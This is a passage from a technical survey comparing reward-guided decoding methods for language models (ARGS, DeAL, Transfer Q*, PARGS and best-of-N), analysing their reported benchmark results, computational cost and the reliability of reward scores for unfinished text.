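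Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline because it tends to repeat itself. In one published example, a user asks about a Christmas light show, and the greedy response repeatedly asks how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. Breaking the loop would improve the response, and ordinary sampling can do that without a reward model. Khanov and colleagues also report higher rewards than greedy decoding for smaller OPT models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, again as measured by a reward model.

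Rashid and colleagues found a larger gain on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. With GPT2-large as the base model, ARGS earned an average reward of 1.57 over 100 samples, against −0.11 for top-$k$ sampling. The standard errors are 0.21 and 0.28, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But ARGS chose its tokens greedily while the baseline sampled, so the gain may not come from the reward scores alone. The outputs were scored by a reward model for complete responses, separate from the one Rashid and colleagues trained for their own method, but it may not have been independent of the model that guided ARGS.

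The gains on other tasks were smaller. The average rose from −1.42 to −0.97 on HH-RLHF dialogue and from −0.18 to 0.01 on UltraFeedback. Neither difference reaches two standard errors.

### The same settings on four tasks

Xie and colleagues ran ARGS on dialogue, summarisation, harmful requests and mathematics, always with $w = 1.5$ and $k = 30$. The average reward in the table comes from the reward model that guided the decoding.

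| Task and base model | Reward, unguided | Reward, ARGS | Task measure | Unguided | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3B | 2.35 | 2.51 | Wins or ties against unguided | n/a | 56.3% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 8B | 2.61 | 2.72 | Wins or ties against unguided | n/a | 52.7% |
| TL;DR, Llama 1B | −0.16 | 0.65 | ROUGE-L | 0.203 | 0.235 |
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 0.04 | 0.94 | ROUGE-L | 0.255 | 0.286 |
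| AdvBench, Llama 1B | −2.85 | −2.53 | Harmful outputs | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| AdvBench, Llama 3B | −2.75 | −2.31 | Harmful outputs | 48.6% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | −2.45 | −3.82 | Correct solutions | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | −0.85 | −1.34 | Correct solutions | 61.5% | 55.0% |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated one. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions. Xie and colleagues added "Sure here's" to them to provoke compliance, so a lower figure is better. ARGS did better than unguided decoding on both measures for summaries and harmful requests. The dialogue gains were slight, and the GPT-4 comparisons again include ties.

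On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, decoding with these scores instead lowered accuracy, by 8.5 points for the smaller model and 6.5 for the larger. GPT-4 judged the solutions and was told to fail any that contained a wrong step. All the accuracy figures are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test on 200 problems. If the test was that size, the standard error of each difference is around 5 points, and neither drop is conclusive by itself.

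The rewards also fell, which is more informative. The reward model that guided ARGS scored its finished solutions lower than unguided ones. Correct prefix values would have ruled this out if the unguided model decoded greedily.

The same kind of reward model helped when it scored finished solutions. Best-of-16 raised accuracy to 63.5% for the smaller model and 70.5% for the larger, so the harm probably came from how ARGS scored and chose unfinished text. The smaller model's rewards are a reason for caution about the exact figures. Its reward rose only from −2.45 unguided to −2.35 with best-of-8, then to 0.52 with best-of-16. If rewards were normally distributed, going from one sample to eight should raise the reward about four times as much as going from eight to sixteen.

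Rashid and colleagues also found a drop on English-to-German translation, using Gemma-2b as both the base model and the reward model. They trained the reward model on pairs of original and corrected translations. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 31.7 with greedy decoding to 29.4 with ARGS. The reported error ranges of 3.6 and 3.4 overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that ARGS hurt translation.

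### Longer text

These tasks mostly call for short responses, and Khanov and colleagues capped theirs at 128 tokens. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ARGS on translating Chinese literary passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model had 88.5% accuracy on validation pairs. The researchers scored the translations with an automatic measure and counted the sentences that had no counterpart in the other language, often because the model had omitted or added something.

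| Target language | Quality, unguided | Quality, ARGS | Unmatched sentences, unguided | Unmatched sentences, ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 64.0 | 10.5% | 31.5% |
| Russian | 86.3 | 43.0 | 4.2% | 33.0% |
| German | 89.0 | 52.0 | 4.4% | 40.0% |

These losses are much larger than those on the short translations. If the quality score counts an unmatched sentence as zero, dividing it by the share of matched sentences gives the average quality of the sentences that do match. On that assumption, the English average hardly changes, from 94.2 without guidance to 93.5 with ARGS, so nearly all of the English loss comes from unmatched sentences. The average falls from 93.1 to 86.6 in German and from 90.1 to 64.2 in Russian, so the translated sentences themselves also got worse.

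Myopia would explain omitted sentences well, because a translation that skips a sentence can still read smoothly, and the reward model can detect the gap only by comparing the translation with the source. But translations that stopped too early would produce similar figures. The mismatch between ARGS's scores for finished and unfinished text could cut a translation short, as could a low limit on output length.

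Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of token-level guidance to the "curse of horizon", meaning that the link between one token and the final reward becomes unreliable over a long text. They also describe ARGS as myopic. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation, because it doesn't vary passage length while keeping everything else the same.

The reward model's errors on finished text may account for part of the loss. Best-of-60 improved the English translations to 91.0 but lowered the Russian score by about 1 point, to 84.9, and the German score by about 6 points, to 82.7. ARGS lowered the Russian and German scores much more, by 43 and 37 points.

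### How scores near chance can still raise the reward

ARGS can gain 1.1 points on HH-RLHF even though ordinary reward models often do little better than chance at picking the preferred response from its opening, because the gain requires only a small average improvement per token. Spread over 128 tokens, it is less than 0.01 points per token. If each step were a choice between two tokens whose true values differed by 0.1 points, picking the better one 59% of the time would add about 1.1 points over the whole response, compared with picking at random.

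The reported gain is also measured by the guiding model's own final score rather than by human labels. If that model gives higher scores to text with polite phrases wherever they occur, choosing one early raises the score immediately and may still raise it at the end. ARGS can therefore improve the final score even if the model can't predict which of two half-written answers will be more helpful.

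A few tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal, may also matter far more than the average accuracy suggests. A reward model that recognises refusals could steer these replies well even if its scores for later tokens are mostly noise. This would be consistent with the AdvBench results, but Xie and colleagues don't report which tokens ARGS changed.

### Do style and correctness explain the difference?

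The most natural explanation is that a reward model can judge style from the first few words but often can't judge correctness until near the end. It can detect a friendly tone in five words, but a flawed maths solution may look as good as a correct one until a wrong sum in the last line. Xie and colleagues' results broadly fit this explanation, since ARGS helped with dialogue and harmful requests but hurt mathematics.

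The other tasks fit this explanation less well. ROUGE-L rose on summaries, which suggests that the content moved closer to the reference as well as the style. ARGS hurt translation the most, even though a reader can check an unfinished translation against its source sentence by sentence. No experiment here separates style from content, so the explanation is still an inference. To test it, researchers could guide one base model on the same prompts with two reward models, one trained to judge tone and the other to judge accuracy.

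Response length probably matters, but it can help or hurt. If steering had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error at each token, it would spoil 12% of 128-token responses and 64% of 1,024-token ones. Small improvements would also accumulate over a longer text. Length can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where solutions usually take only a few sentences. How easily a response recovers from a bad token may matter more. One wrong digit in a math solution can ruin everything calculated from it, while an awkward word does little harm to a friendly reply.

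Prefix scores may also improve near the end of a response, so that ARGS makes better choices there. Rashid and colleagues ran a small test in which two people read pairs of summaries and chose the more promising one, then checked whether a complete-response reward model agreed. Agreement was 50% when the pairs showed a quarter of each summary, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% for the full text. They used 40 pairs, ten at each length, and left out ties. Eight agreements out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%, so the rise at the end could be due to chance. If the rise is real, it comes too late to be much use, because agreement is still only 50% when three quarters of the choices have been made.

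### The decoder can make bad scores worse

Xie and colleagues also tested token-level beam search on GSM8K. This method keeps eight partial solutions, samples eight possible next tokens for each, and scores the 64 resulting texts. It carries the eight with the highest rewards to the next step, and finally returns the finished solution with the highest reward. Accuracy was 54.5% for the smaller model and 63.5% for the larger, both slightly above unguided decoding, so scoring after every token doesn't always hurt, even in mathematics.

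Two differences from ARGS may explain this, though Xie and colleagues didn't test them separately. The beam search can abandon a solution that goes wrong, and it makes its final choice among finished texts. It also samples its candidates from the base model, so very unlikely tokens seldom appear. A token with a probability of 0.1% appears in eight samples less than 1% of the time. ARGS with $k = 30$ always scores 29 alternatives to the base model's most likely token, even when that token has nearly all the probability.

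The base model's probability gives ARGS some protection. If the correct digit has a probability of 98% and a wrong one has 0.1%, the wrong digit needs a reward advantage of 4.6 points to be chosen at $w = 1.5$. But the reward model has up to 29 chances to make such an error at every token, which adds up to more than 4,000 in a 150-token solution.

The right weight also depends on the reward model. Prefix scores change much more from token to token in some reward models than in others, so $w = 1.5$ can be mild with one and far too strong with another. Khanov and colleagues chose $w$ and $k$ by average reward on a validation set, whereas Xie and colleagues used one setting for all four tasks. If Xie and colleagues had tuned $w$ separately for GSM8K and allowed it to be zero, they would presumably have chosen a much lower value or no steering. That might have avoided the loss without producing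 a gain.

When Khanov and colleagues increased the weight $w$ on HH-RLHF, the average reward rose and then fell, and the text became less coherent at high values. They suggest that a high $w$ favours short-term rewards, which would be myopia. Noise would produce the same curve, because a larger $w$ also multiplies random errors.

Training on complete responses may not be the whole cause of the long-translation failure. Wang and colleagues also tested GenARM, which trains its own reward model to give token-level rewards. Its quality scores of 61.2 for English, 55.7 for Russian and 61.0 for German were about as poor as those of ARGS. Perhaps reward models built for token-level guidance can also fail on long text, or the two methods share some other weakness in how they generate it.

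Researchers could test whether errors in prefix scores are random or myopic by picking random positions in responses and taking two likely next tokens at each. They would score the prefix ending in each token, complete it several times, score the finished responses, and ask a separate judge which prefix reads better. The error is the gap between the two prefix scores minus the gap between the two average final rewards. Random errors would favour the better-reading token about half the time, while myopic errors would favour it consistently. Testing only the tokens that ARGS chose wouldn't work, because ARGS tends to choose tokens whose scores are too high, even when the errors are random.

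## Does completing the text before scoring solve the problem?

A program can finish the text before scoring it, so that the reward model scores only complete responses, as it did in training. For each candidate token, a language model writes the rest of the response, the reward model scores the finished text, and the program assigns that score to the candidate. The program then keeps the chosen token, discards the completions, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

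In the wool-rug example, one rollout per word would be enough to show that "simply" leads to bleach and "first" to better advice, because every completion of a given word earned the same reward. In practice, rewards vary between completions, so one rollout gives only a rough estimate of a candidate's value.

### DeAL looks ahead greedily

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, start from the observation that many goals make no sense for half a response. Nobody can tell from an opening whether the answer will stay under ten words, for example. Their method, whose name stands for Decoding-time Alignment, works as follows:

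1. The base model proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. It extends each candidate by up to $l$ more tokens, always taking the most probable one.
3. A scoring function $h$, which can be a reward model or a simple check, reads the extended text.
4. The program picks the candidate with the highest combined score and discards the extensions:

$$c(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \lambda\, h(x, y_{1:t+l})$$

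All candidates share the text before position $t$, so this rule differs from ARGS only in that the reward model scores text extended by $l$ more tokens. If the extension always reaches the end of the response, the final reward can't fall below that of greedy decoding. Greedy extension also adds no sampling noise, but it scores each candidate on a single continuation, which may not be typical.

Huang and colleagues trained three small, 125-million-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for both. Human annotators then judged the responses of MPT-7B-instruct.

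| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Beam search, harmlessness model picks at the end | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| DeAL, harmlessness model | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness model | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Every figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is consistent with 30 responses per cell. If so, the joint model's 7-point lead over the safety prompt on helpfulness could easily be due to chance, but its 37-point lead on HarmfulQ probably isn't.

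Choosing among finished beam-search responses improved harmlessness much less than DeAL did with the same harmlessness model. But beam search tends to produce near-copies, so independent samples would have been a harder baseline to beat. Huang and colleagues didn't compare DeAL with ARGS, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from looking ahead. They also don't state the lookahead length for these experiments.

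Completing the text before scoring does not fix a badly chosen reward. When the helpfulness model was used for steering, only 20% of the answers to harmful questions were harmless, a lower share than without steering.

Lookahead also can't find good text if none of the candidates lead to it. In a test on summaries of at most ten words, 16% of Falcon-7B's summaries met the limit when the prompt stated it. With DeAL instead of that instruction, 44% did, but the share of factually faithful summaries fell from 79% to 48%. Huang and colleagues explain that the five candidates at each step rarely led to a good short summary. With both the instruction and DeAL, 73% of summaries met the limit and 72% were faithful.

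### Transfer Q* and the comparison with ARGS

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, give the job of completing the text to an *aligned model*, one that preference training has already tuned. In their main experiments this is a DPO model. Their method, Transfer $Q^*$, takes these steps for every token:

1. The aligned model proposes 10 next tokens.
2. It writes one complete response after each of them.
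3. The reward model scores the 10 finished responses.
4. The program weights each candidate by its probability under the aligned model times $\exp(\text{score}/\alpha)$, with $\alpha = 1$, and draws the next token from these weights.

GPT-4 compared the results with those of other methods on 300 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that Transfer $Q^*$ won or tied.

| Opponent | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | Nectar, OpenChat 7B |
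|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the unaligned model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| ARGS on the aligned model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Aligned model without steering | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Controlled Decoding | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

The second row is the fair test of prefix scoring against rollouts, because both methods start from the same aligned model. Ties count as wins for Transfer $Q^*$, but even at 68% it won more often than it lost if fewer than 36% of the comparisons were ties. This is the best direct evidence that finishing the text helps.

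However, ARGS may not have performed at its best. In one published example, a user asks for code to convert 31 to binary, and ARGS produces a numbered list of other numbers to convert. Repetition like this could just as easily come from a poorly chosen weight or a weak base model as from bad prefix scores.

In another published example, Transfer $Q^*$ made an error even though the reward model had complete solutions to score at every token. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, it wrote that each term is three times the one before. The correct rule is to double the previous term and add 2, so the next term is 126.

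### Who should write the rest?

If the base model writes the rollouts, their mean reward estimates the average value, which assumes that steering stops after the current token. An aligned model continues more as a steered decoder would. Consider again prefix A, which the base model finishes with a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B, which always leads to 4. Rollouts from the target distribution $\pi^*$ give A these values:

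| Value of prefix A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over base-model rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Soft value | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Average over rollouts from $\pi^*$ | 6.0 | 3.2 |

Under strong steering, estimates from the aligned rollouts are close to the soft value and correctly rank A above B. Under weak steering, they are too high by about as much as estimates from the base-model rollouts are too low. They are too high because the average reward under $\pi^*$ leaves out the penalty for departing from the base model.

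Transfer $Q^*$ also takes its token probabilities from the aligned model, so it applies the reward twice. If the aligned model already matched $\pi^*$, sampling from it would be enough. At $\beta = 1$, this would produce A 79% of the time, and the extra weighting would raise that to 96%. The extra weighting makes more sense when the aligned model falls short of its target, or when its developers trained it on other preferences.

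For that second case, Chakraborty and colleagues multiply each rollout's score by the probability of that completion under a model aligned to the new reward, divided by its probability under the available model. Averaged over many rollouts, this product gives the value under the aligned model, which nobody has trained. With only one rollout per candidate, the ranking can depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Two candidates with scores of 1 and 5 and probability ratios of 2 and 0.5 get 2 and 2.5, but adding 1 to both scores gives 4 and 3 and reverses the order. Over many rollouts the ratios average to one, so adding a constant to the scores raises every candidate's value equally and doesn't change the order.

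The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of which model completes the text. Chakraborty and colleagues compared Transfer $Q^*$ with a version of Controlled Decoding that had no trained prefix scorer and presumably estimated values from the base model's completions. Transfer $Q^*$ did better, but it also steered a better model. A cleaner experiment would keep the aligned model's token probabilities and change only which model completes the text.

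### What does it cost?

Take a response of 128 tokens with 10 candidates and one rollout each. After the first token, each rollout has 127 tokens left to write, then 126, and so on down to zero:

$$10 \times (127 + 126 + \dots + 0) = 10 \times \frac{127 \times 128}{2} = 81{,}280$$

If the program instead chooses among 10 segments of 16 tokens, it makes only eight choices. Counting the candidate segments as well as their completions, it generates

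$$10 \times (128 + 112 + 96 + \dots + 16) = 10 \times 576 = 5{,}760$$

Best-of-10 generates $10 \times 128 = 1{,}280$ tokens. Scoring at every token therefore requires generating 63.5 times as many tokens as best-of-10, and scoring every 16 tokens requires 4.5 times as many. Running the ten rollouts in parallel shortens the wait, but each choice still has to be final before the next set of rollouts can begin. Rollouts at every token therefore take more than 8,000 steps of generation, compared with 128 for best-of-10 in parallel.

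The number of rollout tokens needed for token-level scoring grows with the square of the response length. A 1,024-token response takes 5.2 million, about 512 times as many tokens as best-of-10 generates. Chakraborty and colleagues give no timings. They say they followed ARGS in capping prompts at 128 tokens and responses at 2,048, but in ARGS, Khanov and colleagues capped responses at 128, so Chakraborty and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers. If the caps are correct as written, a single full-length response would take 21 million rollout tokens.

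Researchers who work on these methods agree that the amount of computation is a problem. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to both DeAL and Transfer $Q^*$. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) says that a lookahead for every token takes a prohibitive amount of computation, blames this for low adoption, and proposes a more efficient version. Huang and colleagues suggest letting a model that needs less computation write the lookahead, but the scores would then describe how that model finishes the text.

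### How noisy is one rollout?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that steering by rollout averages can't lower the expected reward below what the aligned model gets alone. The proof assumes exact averages, but the algorithm works from samples, as they acknowledge in an appendix, and uses only one per candidate.

Let rollout rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and let two sibling prefixes differ in value by 0.05. With $n$ rollouts from each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

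$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With one rollout per candidate, the standard error is 1.41, and the better sibling scores higher about 51% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the gap, requires $n = 2/0.025^2 = 3{,}200$ rollouts per candidate. Using that many at every token would take 260 million tokens for one 128-token response.

Detecting a gap of 0.05 points between two candidates isn't worth the rollouts it takes, because choosing the wrong one loses so little. Large gaps take far fewer rollouts to detect. If two candidates differ by 1 point, one rollout from each picks the better one 76% of the time. Rollout noise also isn't biased towards confident wording, so it doesn't push towards bad answers as myopic prefix scores do.

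The soft value is harder to estimate from base-model rollouts than the average is, because at high $\beta$ it depends mostly on a few rare, high-scoring completions that a small sample can easily miss.

### A shortened rollout is another prefix

The obvious way to reduce computation is to stop each rollout early. Huang and colleagues looked 32 tokens ahead in their tests on keywords and summary length. This suited those tasks because the whole output was one short sentence. In a response of 128 tokens, the same lookahead reaches the end only from token 96 onwards. For the first 95 tokens, the reward model still scores an unfinished text, although a longer one. The saving is also modest. With 10 candidates, the rollouts would still take 35,680 tokens, 44% of the number needed to run every rollout to the end.

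Scoring a longer prefix is not necessarily much more accurate. Xie and colleagues found that 45 extra tokens raised the accuracy of ordinary reward models by only 3 points. However, they tested existing pairs of responses, while a lookahead shows what the base model is likely to write after each candidate. If the base model mentions bleach within five words of "simply", a short rollout will include it, and even a reward model that judges only how a fragment reads may give it a lower score. A short rollout would still miss an error in the last line of a calculation.

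A length limit can cut off a rollout before the response ends, so the reward model still scores unfinished text. Several responses published with Transfer $Q^*$ break off in the middle of a list or a piece of code. If the rollouts stopped at the same limit, many of the texts the reward model scored were also incomplete. Best-of-N has the same problem when the limit is tight.

### When are rollouts worth the price?

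Best-of-N with the same number of tokens is the natural comparison, since it also scores only finished text. On HH-RLHF, Xie and colleagues found that best-of-16 won or tied 69.0% of comparisons with unguided decoding for the 3B model and 67.3% for the 8B model. The corresponding figures for ARGS were 56.3% and 52.7%. Chakraborty and colleagues use best-of-N as the "oracle" in a figure and present their own method, Transfer $Q^*$, as narrowing the gap to it.

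The running-total model, in which each token adds an independent amount to the reward, gives a rough comparison. We assume that the program draws its 10 candidates at random and keeps the one with the best average rollout. The gains are in standard deviations of the final reward.

| Rollout scheme | Tokens | Gain | Best-of-N at equal cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per candidate, every token | 81,280 | 2.9 | Best-of-635 | 3.1 |
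| One per candidate, every 16 tokens | 5,760 | 2.4 | Best-of-45 | 2.2 |
| Ten per candidate, every 16 tokens | 46,080 | 3.8 | Best-of-360 | 2.9 |

In this model, rollouts at every token yield a lower reward than best-of-N, while several rollouts at a few points yield a clearly higher one. Real text won't follow the model closely, and a higher reward may partly reflect the reward model's mistakes. But the comparison suggests that a program should make fewer choices and estimate each one more accurately. It should also keep the highest-scoring finished rollout, since returning that text takes no extra computation.

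*LatticeSMC* (2026) tests rollouts on generators that write a sequence in four chunks, refining each chunk over many passes. Its program runs several sequences side by side, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Adding one, two or four rollouts per sequence after each of the first two chunks gave a lower reward than using the same computation to run more sequences. With four sequences, the shortfall grew from 0.029 with one rollout to 0.071 with four rollouts. Even with four rollouts, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about nine (2.2 on a logarithmic scale), so the program often dropped sequences it should have kept. Sixteen rollouts raised the reward by 0.058 but took 20 times as much computation as writing the sequence itself. These generators differ from ordinary token-by-token models, so the figures may not apply to them.

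Some newer methods try to use rollouts more selectively. *MAXS* (2026), a method for language-model agents, rolls out several possible next steps and stops early if their scores barely differ, which saves computation on choices that hardly matter. Its scores combine the model's own probabilities with measures of stability. A version based on single-rollout rewards would need care, because ten equally good candidates can get quite different scores by chance.

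Wang and colleagues reuse more of the text that rollouts produce than Transfer $Q^*$ does, which keeps only one token. Their program stores segments with high rewards, such as well-translated sentences, and has the base model write new rollouts that build on them. This requires a reward that makes sense for a segment, which is easier to define in translation, where each sentence can be checked against its source, than in open-ended conversation.

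Rollouts are reasonable when a response has a few decisions with large consequences, such as whether to refuse or which proof method to use, and the remaining text is short enough to finish several times. They also suit goals that a program can check exactly, like required keywords, because the program's score of a finished text has no reward-model error. For choosing every token of a long answer, best-of-N is usually a better use of the same computation. A developer who expects to steer many responses can also generate the rollouts once and train a network to predict their scores.

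## Can a prefix inherit the preference label of its full response?

A reward model can be trained on prefixes without new rollouts by cutting short the responses in an existing preference dataset, which has two complete responses to each prompt and a label for which one is preferred. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proposed cutting both responses to the same length and giving each prefix the label of its full response. For example, if an annotator preferred an answer that opens with "Start by blotting" to one that opens with "Start by scrubbing", the reward model also trains on the two openings, with "Start by blotting" labeled as preferred.

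They call the method PARGS, for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling. At each length $i$, it applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefixes:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,1:i}) - r(x, y_{l,1:i})\big)$$

If one response is shorter, the program pads it to the length of the other. Cutting every pair at every length would make the dataset very large, so Rashid and colleagues draw prefix pairs at random, up to 1.5 or 2 times the size of the original dataset. For summaries, they started with a DeBERTa model trained on complete responses and trained it on the prefixes for one more epoch, which took about two hours on four GPUs. PARGS then decodes as ARGS does with $k = 10$, except that it samples the next token. A greedy version, PARGS-G, picks the highest-scoring token.

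Prefix scores now appear in the loss, so training no longer leaves them free in the way that Theorem 1 describes.

### The score as a chance of winning

Many of these labels are wrong if they are read as verdicts on the prefixes, since a good answer can open badly. Rashid and colleagues read them differently. The label records only that this prefix began a response that won. Their Lemma 2 says that with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive reward model, the scores of two prefixes $a$ and $b$ satisfy

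$$\sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big) = P\big(y^1 \text{ beats } y^2 \mid y^1 \text{ begins with } a,\; y^2 \text{ begins with } b\big)$$

The difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response starting with one is preferred to a response starting with the other, and the misleading labels average out.

Suppose prefix A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B always leads to 4. If annotators choose between finished responses as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, responses that begin with A win $0.5\,\sigma(2) + 0.5\,\sigma(-10) \approx 44\%$ of the time against those that begin with B, so A's score should be 0.24 below B's. None of the prefix values discussed earlier gives this gap. The average puts A 4 points below B, while the best-completion value puts it 2 points above.

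The probabilities in the lemma also come from the responses in the dataset, not from the base model. A developer can therefore use the reward model with a new base model without retraining it. But if the dataset's responses tend to finish some opening badly, that opening gets a low score even when the base model would finish it well.

The equation in Lemma 2 can't hold for every set of prefixes, however expressive the network is. It fails, for example, if we add a prefix C that always leads to a reward of 0. A beats C half the time, so their scores should be equal. B beats C 98% of the time, so B should score 4 above C. But A scores 0.24 below B, which would put it 3.76 above C and imply that A also beats C 98% of the time. No three scores fit all three win rates. The proof assumes that a flexible enough network removes any mismatch, but this mismatch comes from giving each prefix a single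 score. Training would produce a compromise that depends on which pairs are common in the data.

The lemma also assumes unlimited data, which real datasets don't provide. Distinguishing a 55% chance of winning from an even one takes about 400 comparisons, but most pairs of prefixes occur only once, so the network has to generalise from other pairs. Those pairs are rarely siblings, because two responses to the same prompt produce sibling prefixes only if they are cut right after the first word that differs. With responses of 100 tokens and two random cuts per pair, about 2% of response pairs would yield sibling prefixes.

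### A ratio of two policies

Theorem 3 describes what a decoder does with these scores. For any length $i$, the penalised objective has its own optimal policy over prefixes of that length:

$$\pi_i(y_{1:i} \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:i} \mid x)\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y_{1:i})\big)$$

Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS chooses each next token with probability

$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y_{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{1:i-1} \mid x)}$$

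This ratio would be exactly a policy's next-token probability if $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i-1}$ described that same policy at two lengths, but in general they don't. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the base model chooses between A and B with equal probability. The policy for prefixes this short begins with A 44% of the time, while the policy for finished responses begins with A 79% of the time. PARGS follows the short-prefix policy at this step, so it chooses A less often than it would under the target distribution $\pi^*$.

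Rashid and colleagues conclude that the method matches no single RLHF policy. They accept this because it makes decoding feasible, and argue that no prefix length gives a better policy than another. That argument is unconvincing because annotators judged finished responses and users read them, which is a reason to prefer the policy for full length. The policies for all lengths would agree if each prefix score equalled the soft value, but the inherited labels don't train the scores to approximate it.

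The proof of Theorem 3 relies only on the decoding formula, not on how the reward model was trained. The same ratio therefore describes ARGS when ARGS samples its tokens, so any advantage of PARGS over ARGS must come from better scores.

### PARGS against ARGS

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on summaries, dialogue and general instructions. A separate reward model trained on complete responses scored 100 outputs from each method, and GPT-4 compared the sampled version of PARGS with ARGS.

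| Task and base model | Reward, ARGS | Reward, greedy PARGS | GPT-4: PARGS wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT2-large | 1.57 | 2.06 | 73%, 0%, 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | −0.97 | −0.97 | 49%, 11%, 40% |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 42%, 23%, 35% |

The clearest result is on TL;DR, where sampled PARGS averaged 2.36 with a standard error of 0.20, against 1.57 with a standard error of 0.21 for ARGS. A paired significance test gave $p = 0.000005$. But ARGS used greedy decoding, and the gap shrinks from 0.79 to 0.49 when PARGS does too. That is less than two standard errors of the difference if greedy PARGS has a standard error similar to that of sampled PARGS.

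On dialogue, the greedy versions tied. Sampled PARGS did slightly better than ARGS, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.46$). On UltraFeedback, sampled PARGS also averaged 0.21, with $p = 0.04$. If GPT-4 judged 100 pairs per task, its preference for PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback is within one standard error of an even split. Six human evaluators favoured PARGS more strongly on UltraFeedback, with 9 wins, 10 ties and 1 loss in 20 comparisons. On English-to-German translation, where ARGS had scored below greedy decoding, greedy PARGS scored 1.5 BLEU points above it, but the error ranges again overlap widely.

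Even the TL;DR lead depends on the settings. When the prefix dataset was the same size as the original one, PARGS averaged 1.64, barely more than ARGS. When it was 50% larger, PARGS averaged 2.32. In a separate sweep over the reward weight at $k = 10$, the average rose from −0.02 at a weight of 0.5 to 3.88 at 1.5, then fell to 2.65 at 2.5. The settings listed for the main experiment also include a weight of 1.5 and $k = 10$, yet that experiment gave 2.36, so something else must have differed. When Rashid and colleagues reran both methods for their 2025 paper, PARGS averaged 1.56 on TL;DR and 1.63 on dialogue, compared with 1.46 and 1.41 for ARGS. PARGS led on both, but its TL;DR lead was only 0.10, down from 0.79.

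In GPT-4 evaluations, best-of-10 beat PARGS on dialogue (53% to 36%) and UltraFeedback (52% to 29%), but PARGS won on TL;DR (55% to 45%). PARGS needs much less computation than best-of-10 when the reward model is small. Rashid and colleagues estimate that, with Llama-2-7b and the DeBERTa reward model, PARGS adds 47% to the base model's computation, while best-of-10 adds 900%.

### One win in three

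In 2025, Rashid and colleagues, who developed PARGS, criticized it using a constructed dataset of three comparisons. The best response shares a prefix with two other responses, and it wins its comparison while the other two lose theirs. The shared prefix therefore wins only one comparison in three, so a reward model trained on inherited labels ranks it below the alternative, even though it leads to the best response.

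If all three comparisons are against the same rival prefix, the loss is lowest when the shared prefix scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ less than the rival. At $w = 1.5$, this gap cuts the prefix's odds by almost two thirds, so a greedy decoder may never reach the best response.

This is an objection only if you think a prefix should get credit for its best completion, and the soft value doesn't meet that standard either. The counterexample reveals a more serious problem with data collection. The ratio of one win to two losses depends on which responses happened to be in the dataset, and adding two more bad endings would lower the score further without any change to the base model.

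Inherited labels have another weakness, which doesn't depend on choosing the best-completion value. They record which response won but not by how much. Suppose that prefix A leads to a reward of 12 with probability 40% and to 2 otherwise, while B always leads to 4. A's average is 6, its best completion earns 12, and its soft value lies between the two, so all three values rank A above B. But responses that begin with A win only 47% of comparisons with B. The labels don't show that A's wins are larger than its losses, so the reward model learns to prefer B.

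### How long must a prefix be?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often truncating two responses changes which one is preferred. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports a fairly direct test. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, cut both responses in each pair at the same position, and had two language models (Zephyr and a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B) write several completions of each prefix. They conclude that the original preference holds when the prefixes are long enough. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a prefix that contains nearly the whole response leaves little room for the preference to change.

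The finding is consistent with Qi and colleagues' result that training on only the first 40% of each response did not reduce overall accuracy. They suggest that truncation can even help by removing less relevant text from the end. But short prefixes matter most for a decoder, and their inherited labels are the least reliable.

### Filtering the labels

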